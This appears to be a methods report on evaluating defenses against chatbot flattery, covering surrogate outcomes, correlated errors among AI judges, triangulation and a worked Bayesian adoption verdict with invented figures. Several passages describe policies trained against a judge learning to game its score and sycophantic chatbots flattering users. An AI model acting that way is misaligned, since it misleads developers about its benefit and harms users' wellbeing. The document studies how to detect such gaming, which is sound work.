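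*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 industry experts, who largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. They thought the published record exaggerates how common reversals are because reversals make better stories. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) analyzed 200 Netflix experiments and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. It concludes that testing more ideas quickly is worth the loss in reliability.

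That record is good evidence that early use of a product predicts later use. It is much weaker evidence about wellbeing, since someone may return to a chatbot every night because they have become dependent on it. The experts also named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, and a defense against flattery is such a change. In one experiment they cite, Microsoft deliberately showed worse results on its search engine, Bing. People put more effort into refining their searches, which could look like engagement, but gradually came back less often.

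### What would validate a judge's score

A correlation across users between a judge's score and later wellbeing can't validate the score, because it mixes the effect of the conversation with differences between people. The developer needs to run randomized comparisons between policies and measure the change in score and the change in later wellbeing in each one. If the score is a good surrogate, the change in score will predict the change in wellbeing across many comparisons.

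Sigerson and colleagues prefer surrogates learned from experiments for the same reason. They cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which methods based on observational data often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. But learning an index's weights from experiments alone takes at least as many long-term experiments as the index has components, and few companies have enough. Even a few can still show whether an existing index predicts well.

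A trial with several policies would need fewer people per comparison. With ten policies and 800 people per arm, 8,000 people provide nine independent comparisons. The policies should include some that have been heavily optimized against the judge, as well as defended ones. Sigerson and colleagues report that surrogates work well only for experiments of the same type, so a score validated on changes in tone may fail on policies that have learned to game it.

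Chance differences between arms could make a useless score look valid. Suppose all ten policies have identical effects. With 800 people per arm, the arms will still differ by around 0.05 SD by chance. An arm that happens to contain more cheerful people will have both higher judge scores and higher later wellbeing. If the two measures correlate at 0.3 across users, a plot of these chance differences will also have a slope of about 0.3. The slope would reflect only the correlation across users, but the developer would have mistaken it for experimental evidence.

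Sigerson and colleagues suggest splitting each experiment's participants in two, then estimating the change in the early measure from one half and the change in the outcome from the other. When the early measure is a judge's score, the developer has an even simpler option. Judging is cheap, so the developer can score each policy on thousands of conversations with people outside the trial, which makes the scores precise and keeps their errors separate from those in the outcome.

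### Why training on a surrogate can undo its validation

Suppose a developer finds that each extra point of judge score goes with a 0.10 SD gain in wellbeing across policies not trained on the score. In those policies, 0.8 of each extra point was true benefit and 0.2 was bias. The developer then trains a new policy on the score, which rises by 2 points. The validated relationship predicts a gain of 0.20 SD. But bias was easier to produce in training, so the 2 points consist of 0.5 points of benefit and 1.5 of bias. If wellbeing depends only on the benefit, the actual gain is about 0.06 SD.

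The original validation was sound, but it covered only the ways of raising the score that those policies happened to use. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same problem in online platforms. A team might find that people who are active seven days after joining an experiment are also active after sixty, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day sixty as it did before.

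A developer who trains on a validated score has to validate it again by comparing the new policy with the previous one in a randomized trial. Between trials, the developer can watch for problems using early measures that are not used in training. For example, if the judge's score rises while users' contact with friends falls, the score probably no longer predicts long-term outcomes as it did before. Using the score only to compare finished policies is safer than training on it, because choosing among a few policies gives much less opportunity to exploit the score's flaws than thousands of training steps do.

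Scarce long-term data can also guide training that relies mostly on short-term feedback. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) first use plentiful short-term feedback to train a family of policies, for example by giving different weights to different signals. They then use long-term feedback to learn which policy to use in each situation. In a numerical illustration with 50 parameters, short-term data was enough to set 49 of them well, which reduced the need for long-term data by about 98%.

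For wellbeing, the family might contain policies that balance comfort and frankness differently, and developers would choose among them using answers from users a month later. This is a sensible use of a small number of follow-ups. But developers can only choose from the policies that short-term training has produced, so if every policy in the family has learned to flatter, the one they choose will flatter too.

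### Three ways to train for later outcomes

Anderson and colleagues propose three training signals that look beyond the user's immediate approval. The easiest to measure is a set of markers for single replies, based on psychological research. A judge could check whether a reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites them to consider another person's perspective, and keeps emotional support separate from agreement. These criteria are better than warmth, but a policy could still learn to game them, for example by ending every reply with "How do you think she sees it?" Anderson and colleagues say the markers first need to be validated against outcomes that matter.

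The second signal costs more. A model learns to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part, and its predictions then provide feedback after every turn, long before the outcome is known. To limit gaming, Anderson and colleagues point to potential-based shaping, a technique that rewards changes in the prediction. If $\Phi_t$ is the prediction after turn $t$, the bonus for the next turn is

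$$\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$$

in the simplest version, which sets the final $\Phi$ to zero. Suppose the predicted chance of a good outcome starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 after a soothing reply and then drops to 0.6. The bonuses are +0.2, −0.1 and, when the conversation ends, −0.6. They add up to −0.5, as they would for any conversation that started at 0.5. Impressing the predictor therefore earns the policy nothing overall, and only the real outcome, which the developer adds later, can make one conversation worth more than another.

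This protection disappears if the developer has no real outcome for most conversations and uses the final prediction instead. The predictor is then an ordinary judge, and the policy can game it. The predictor may also be inaccurate. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of users' answers to surveys about individual posts typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Predicting someone's regret a month later from half a conversation is probably harder.

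The signal that takes the most effort to collect compares whole conversations, or series of conversations, by how they turned out. Training would favor conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity over those that left the user saying "I wish I'd seen it sooner". Nobody has to judge which reply made the difference, but someone has to collect the outcomes over weeks. Users who feel let down may not answer, and those who do may still see events the way the chatbot described them. Anderson and colleagues would combine these signals with separate targets for truthfulness and support, and with explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement.

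They consider three objections besides the worry that long-term outcomes are too noisy and private to train on. One is that training on immediate preferences is the right default because it produces assistants that people like using, while an assistant trained for long-term wellbeing might seem intrusive or preachy. They reply that the default can stay, because they are only asking for an additional mode that users can choose. This answers the objection but complicates evaluation, because people who choose a frank mode probably differ from those who don't. The developer would have to randomly assign either the frank or the default version to people who are willing to try the frank one.

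Another objection is that training for wellbeing imposes the developer's values on users. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the assistant's role, see brief reasons when it disagrees, and overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. A more basic problem is that someone has to decide which outcomes count before training begins, and users can't change that decision by overruling individual replies.

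The last objection is that product changes, such as clearer modes or prompts to take a break, would be enough without changing training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for short-term approval would keep undermining such features. That is plausible, but some evidence favors the objection. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the neutral chatbot did better than the sycophantic one on social satisfaction, and it relied on a second pass over its replies rather than on new training. A developer testing a new training method should therefore include a simple fix of this kind as an extra arm.

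## Combining imperfect measures into a verdict

A developer may have results from a panel of judges, expert labels, targeted tests, a trial and early signals, and any of them could be wrong. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they study something they can't easily test in a trial, such as the long-term effects of breastfeeding. They compare studies with different weaknesses, which is called triangulation.

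### Measures that fail for different reasons

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define triangulation as combining results from approaches whose main biases differ and are largely unrelated. If three studies can each go wrong for an unrelated reason, they are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer. Applying several statistical methods to one dataset doesn't count, because flaws in the data affect every method. For example, misclassified outcomes can bias the results of several methods in the same direction (*Triangulation in biomedical research*).

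By this standard, having ten judges read the same transcripts is not triangulation. Clinicians add professional knowledge but still rely on those transcripts, while a trial has quite different faults. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing, in advance, approaches that complement one another.

Two sound measures can also disagree because they cover different lengths of time. Lawlor and colleagues discuss three estimates of how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. The estimate from genetic variants was the largest, followed by the one from long-term observation and then the one from drug trials. A better explanation than bias is that genes affect blood pressure for a lifetime, while the observational studies covered about 13 years and the trials fewer than five. The likely biases would have exaggerated the two smaller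 estimates. Similarly, a judge may correctly find that a conversation comforted the user that evening, while a trial correctly shows no benefit after a month.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose three measures each have a 0.75 chance of being right about whether a defense helped, and all three indicate that it did. If the developer starts from even odds and the errors are independent, the chance that the defense helped is

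$$\frac{0.75^3}{0.75^3 + 0.25^3} \approx 0.96$$

If the measures always make the same errors, the second and third add no information, and the chance is 0.75. The table also includes two intermediate cases, in which the measures sometimes share a verdict and otherwise err independently.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that the defense helped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.25 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
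| 1 | 75% |

Real judges can have errors more correlated than 0.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with known preferences. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The equivalent number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation. For these three it is about 1.4. In the 0.75 example, a correlation of 0.56 would give 80%, only slightly better than one measure alone.

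Choosing better judges may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. It lists possible causes, including overly literal reading and a tendency to avoid top marks, but its data couldn't distinguish between them.

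The developer should also treat each conversation, rather than each vote, as one observation. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges voted on 100 pairs of answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent made one side look significantly better (z = 2.03, above the usual cutoff of 1.96), but treating each pair as one observation did not (z = 1.52).

### Finding out what a judge measures

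Even when a judge and the experts agree, the developer may not know what their scores measure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. They reasoned that every score depends on both the trait and the method. In one study they reanalyzed, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and took a word-association test of the same traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but peer ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16, so the ratings mostly captured something other than the four traits.

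A developer can use the same method to check whether a wellbeing judge is actually measuring warmth rather than wellbeing. In the invented matrix below, the judge and the experts rate several hundred conversations for warmth and for how much good they did the user. The users rate the chatbot's warmth and report their own wellbeing a month later. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, or how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself.

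| | Judge: warmth | Judge: wellbeing | Expert: warmth | Expert: wellbeing | User: warmth | User: wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: warmth | (0.92) | | | | | |
| Judge: wellbeing | 0.84 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Expert: warmth | 0.66 | 0.62 | (0.82) | | | |
| Expert: wellbeing | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 | (0.75) | | |
| User: warmth | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.22 | (0.85) | |
| User: wellbeing | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.30 | (0.88) |

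The judge barely distinguishes wellbeing from warmth. Its scores for the two correlate at 0.84, nearly as high as their reliabilities. Its wellbeing score correlates at 0.62 with the experts' ratings of warmth but only 0.30 with their wellbeing scores, and it follows users' ratings of warmth (0.55) much more closely than their later wellbeing (0.17). A developer who looked only at the 0.30 might take it as modest support for the judge. Campbell and Fiske would reject the judge's wellbeing score, because a measure can fail by correlating too highly with something it is supposed to differ from.

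The experts do better. Their wellbeing ratings correlate at 0.38 with users' later wellbeing and at 0.22 with users' ratings of warmth. But the experts' ratings of wellbeing and warmth correlate with each other at 0.40, so warmth probably influences their judgments of wellbeing too. Campbell and Fiske thought this pattern was typical of psychological measures.

Some correlation between warmth and wellbeing is reasonable, since kindness can do people good. The developer should calculate a separate matrix for each policy, as with a judge's error rates.

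### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

Medical researchers often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. Latent-class methods treat the patient's true condition as unknown and estimate each test's error rates from how often the tests agree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a well-known version for errors in patient records. It starts from a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority view, and estimates how often each observer departs from it. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to accurate observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

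A simplified calculation shows why agreement between measures can reveal their accuracy. Suppose a panel, a group of clinicians, and users' friends each judge whether conversations did harm, and each measure is as accurate on harmful conversations as on harmless ones. Let $q$ be twice a measure's accuracy minus 1, so $q$ is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If the measures' errors are independent, twice the rate at which two measures agree, minus 1, equals the product of their $q$ values.

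Suppose the panel agrees with the clinicians 74% of the time and with the friends 66%, and the clinicians agree with the friends 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the panel,

$$q^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

so $q$ is 0.8 and the panel is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the clinicians and 70% for the friends, although nobody knows which conversations did harm.

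Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. Using two tuberculosis tests, they estimated that 2.7% of people in a school district and 71.7% in a sanatorium were infected, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. Among patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method worked well here.

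The method requires the errors to be independent, which Hui and Walter thought reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The error rates must also be the same in both populations. A developer therefore can't use the defended and undefended policies as the two populations, because training may change how often a judge misses harm. Error rates can shift with what the judge reads. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of AI agents doing tasks on websites, in which three judges recognized 84–88% of the successes among the shortest attempts but only 18–48% among the longest.

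Shared errors can reverse the estimated ranking of the measures. Suppose two AI judges are each right 70% of the time and the clinicians are right 80% of the time. Because both judges overrate warmth, they agree with each other 90% of the time, while each agrees with the clinicians 62% of the time. The calculation above would put the judges' accuracy at 95% and the clinicians' at 63%, because it treats whatever the measures have in common as the truth, and here that is largely warmth.

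Standard checks often miss the problem. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which had correlated results among people with the disease. Three common checks identified the correlated pair only 10–12% of the time and wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests 50–65% of the time. Disagreement within a panel is no better guide. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a unanimous panel has a disagreement score of zero whether it is right or wrong.

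Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for correlated errors even when researchers are unsure whether errors are correlated, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. However, their simulation included one test that they knew to be independent of the others. The closest equivalent for wellbeing is probably a measure from outside the transcript, such as reports from friends. More sophisticated voting is no substitute for such a measure, since Kohli found that established methods, including Dawid and Skene's, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that a panel lost through shared errors.

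### Reporting a range

A developer who can't justify a single estimate can report the range that the evidence allows. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, nobody had checked the judge on 20% of an agent's attempts. The other attempts contributed 0.445 to the agent's success rate, so the overall rate had to lie between 0.445, if every unchecked attempt failed, and 0.645, if every one succeeded. The true rate was 0.525. Extrapolating from short attempts gave 0.431, which was below the lowest possible rate.

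In the running example, the panel gives the defended policy 7.9 and the undefended one 7.6. The change in true benefit is 0.3 points minus any change in the panel's bias. If that bias could have fallen or risen by up to 0.6 points, the change in benefit is between −0.3 and 0.9. To establish a gain, the developer needs evidence that the bias rose by less than 0.3.

Targeted tests can help limit how much of a panel's score gain could be bias. Suppose the defended policy scores 0.3 points higher than the undefended one. Tests show that inserting a stock therapeutic phrase raises the score by 0.4 points, and the defended policy uses 0.1 more of these phrases per conversation, so they add 0.04 points of bias. If all other sources of bias add at most 0.2 points in total, the defense has raised benefit by at least 0.06 points.

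The 0.2 limit is an assumption, and the panel's own scores can't justify it. Ameur and colleagues make the same point about limits on shared errors, which should come from outside checks or from a range set in advance. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) avoids such assumptions by finding every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including correlated errors. Ranges like these reflect the uncertainty, but they are often too wide to support a decision.

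### When the direction of a bias is known

A biased measure can provide strong evidence when its result goes against its bias. Users tend to rate flattering chatbots highly, so if they rate a defended policy higher even though it flatters less, that is stronger evidence for the defense than the same result from a neutral measure.

Suppose, with invented figures, that users would rate the defended policy higher with probability 0.40 if the defense works and 0.05 if it doesn't. A higher rating then multiplies the odds that the defense works by 0.40/0.05, or 8. A lower rating multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or 0.63. A developer who started at even odds would put the probability that the defense works at 89% after a higher rating and 39% after a lower one. With a neutral measure that is right 75% of the time, those probabilities would be 75% and 25%.

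This reasoning fails if the defended policy has found a new way to please users, because the 0.05 would then be much too low. The developer should look for new habits in the policy's replies before giving a high rating so much weight. The experts' approval should also count for less, and their disapproval for more, if they helped write the standards that a defense trains for.

### A verdict on the running example

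Before collecting results, the developer writes down three conditions for adopting the defense. The defended policy must not do significantly worse on any targeted test for serious harm, such as encouraging a delusion. The trial must rule out a loss of more than 0.10 SD on the WHO-5. The probability that the defense works must reach 75% after the developer combines the evidence below.

| Evidence (invented figures) | Chance of a favorable result if the defense works | Chance if it doesn't | Effect on odds if favorable | Effect if unfavorable |
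|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel and experts both prefer the defended policy | 0.75 | 0.25 | ×3 | ×0.33 |
| Targeted tests find less encouragement of isolation | 0.80 | 0.40 | ×2 | ×0.33 |
| More trial participants make progress on their goals | 0.60 | 0.15 | ×4 | ×0.47 |
| Users rate conversations higher | 0.40 | 0.05 | ×8 | ×0.63 |

The panel and the experts share a row because both read transcripts and may make the same mistakes. The training judge has no row because its score could easily fall from 8.7 to 8.1 whether or not the defense works. The developer starts from a probability of 0.39, or odds of 0.64, which is the earlier figure for a defense that has passed an artificial test.

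The results then come in, with 800 people in each arm of the trial.

| Measure (invented results) | Undefended | Defended | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's score | 7.6 | 7.9 | Defended |
| Experts' score | 6.6 | 7.1 | Defended |
| Conversations that encourage isolation | 15 of 300 | 4 of 300 | Defended |
| Participants who made progress on their goal | 40% | 46% | Defended |
| User's rating after the chat, from 1 to 7 | 5.8 | 5.6 | Undefended |

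The tests for serious harm find no significant increase. On the WHO-5, the defended arm scores 0.04 SD higher, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.11. That doesn't establish a gain, but it does rule out a loss of 0.10 SD. The odds that the defense works are now

$$0.64 \times 3 \times 2 \times 4 \times 0.63 \approx 9.7$$

or a probability of 91%, so the developer adopts the defense.

The users' ratings conflict with the other results, but the rule gives them little weight because a drop was likely even if the defense worked. If the developer had treated the ratings as a neutral measure and multiplied the odds by 0.33, the probability would still have been 84%. Counting the panel and the experts as separate evidence would have raised the probability to 97%, which is too high.

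Other results would have changed the verdict. If the gain in progress on goals had been 4 percentage points instead of 6, its interval would have included zero, and counting that row as unfavorable would have reduced the probability to 53%. Unfavorable results on the targeted tests would have reduced it to 62%. A WHO-5 difference of −0.05 SD would have blocked adoption because the trial could not have ruled out a loss of 0.10 SD.

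A flaw discovered later could also overturn the verdict. If struggling users had left the defended arm in large numbers, the developer would have to discard the trial. The second condition would then fail, and the other evidence would give only 71%. In most of these cases, the right conclusion would be that the defense is unproven, not that it harms users.

### The costs of the two mistakes

The 75% threshold reflects a judgment that wrongly adopting a defense is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. If the losses from these two errors are $A$ and $R$, the developer should adopt a defense when the probability that it works exceeds $A/(A+R)$, which is 75% when $A = 3R$.

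A high threshold rejects most of the useless defenses but also many good ones. The following figures are based on the assumption that errors in the four kinds of evidence are independent, and they leave out the two safety conditions.

| Threshold | Useless defenses adopted | Working defenses adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2% | 54% |
| 50% | 19% | 88% |

With the higher threshold, the developer rejects nearly half of the defenses that work. If the undefended policy is already in public use, every wrong rejection leaves people talking to a chatbot that flatters them. The lower threshold may be the better choice in that case, especially if the developer can introduce the defense gradually and withdraw it.

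Wrongly adopting a defense does more harm when the developer would not have trained against a wellbeing judge without it. Users then get a policy that exploits the judge instead of the starting model, and the developer may stop looking for problems. The developer also may not notice the mistake as quickly as OpenAI noticed the problem with its flattering update in April 2025.

### Whether evaluators can choose the answer they want

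An evaluator who picks the measures and their weights may be able to reach almost any verdict. Suppose a useless defense has an even chance of looking good on each of five independent measures. If the evaluator names three measures in advance, the defense has a 12.5% chance of looking good on all three. If the evaluator chooses the three after seeing the results, that chance rises to 50%.

Fixing the rule in advance removes this particular freedom, and a simple rule loses little precision. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested methods that learn which voting rule suits a set of judges. These methods improved precision over a fixed rule by less than one percentage point in the comparisons where they helped, and they did worse in others.

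An evaluator can still write a biased rule. The 0.15 in the table, for example, is a guess about how often a useless defense would seem to help people make progress on their goals, and a developer who wants to release the defense has a reason to guess low. Someone without a stake in the release should set such figures. The developer should also publish every result, including those for measures the rule leaves out, so that others can apply their own assumptions. A skeptic who starts from a probability of 10% would reach only 63% on the same evidence and could reasonably ask for another trial. A hedonist would give the users' ratings more weight, and no statistical method can settle that disagreement.

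Sham defenses can test some of the guesses. Running a trial for each sham would cost too much, but the panel, the experts and the targeted tests could assess 40 shams. According to the table, about 10 should convince both the panel and the experts, and about 4 of those should also pass the targeted tests. If all 10 pass, the targeted tests are probably wrong about the same defenses as the readers, and the developer should merge the two rows before looking at any results for the real defense.
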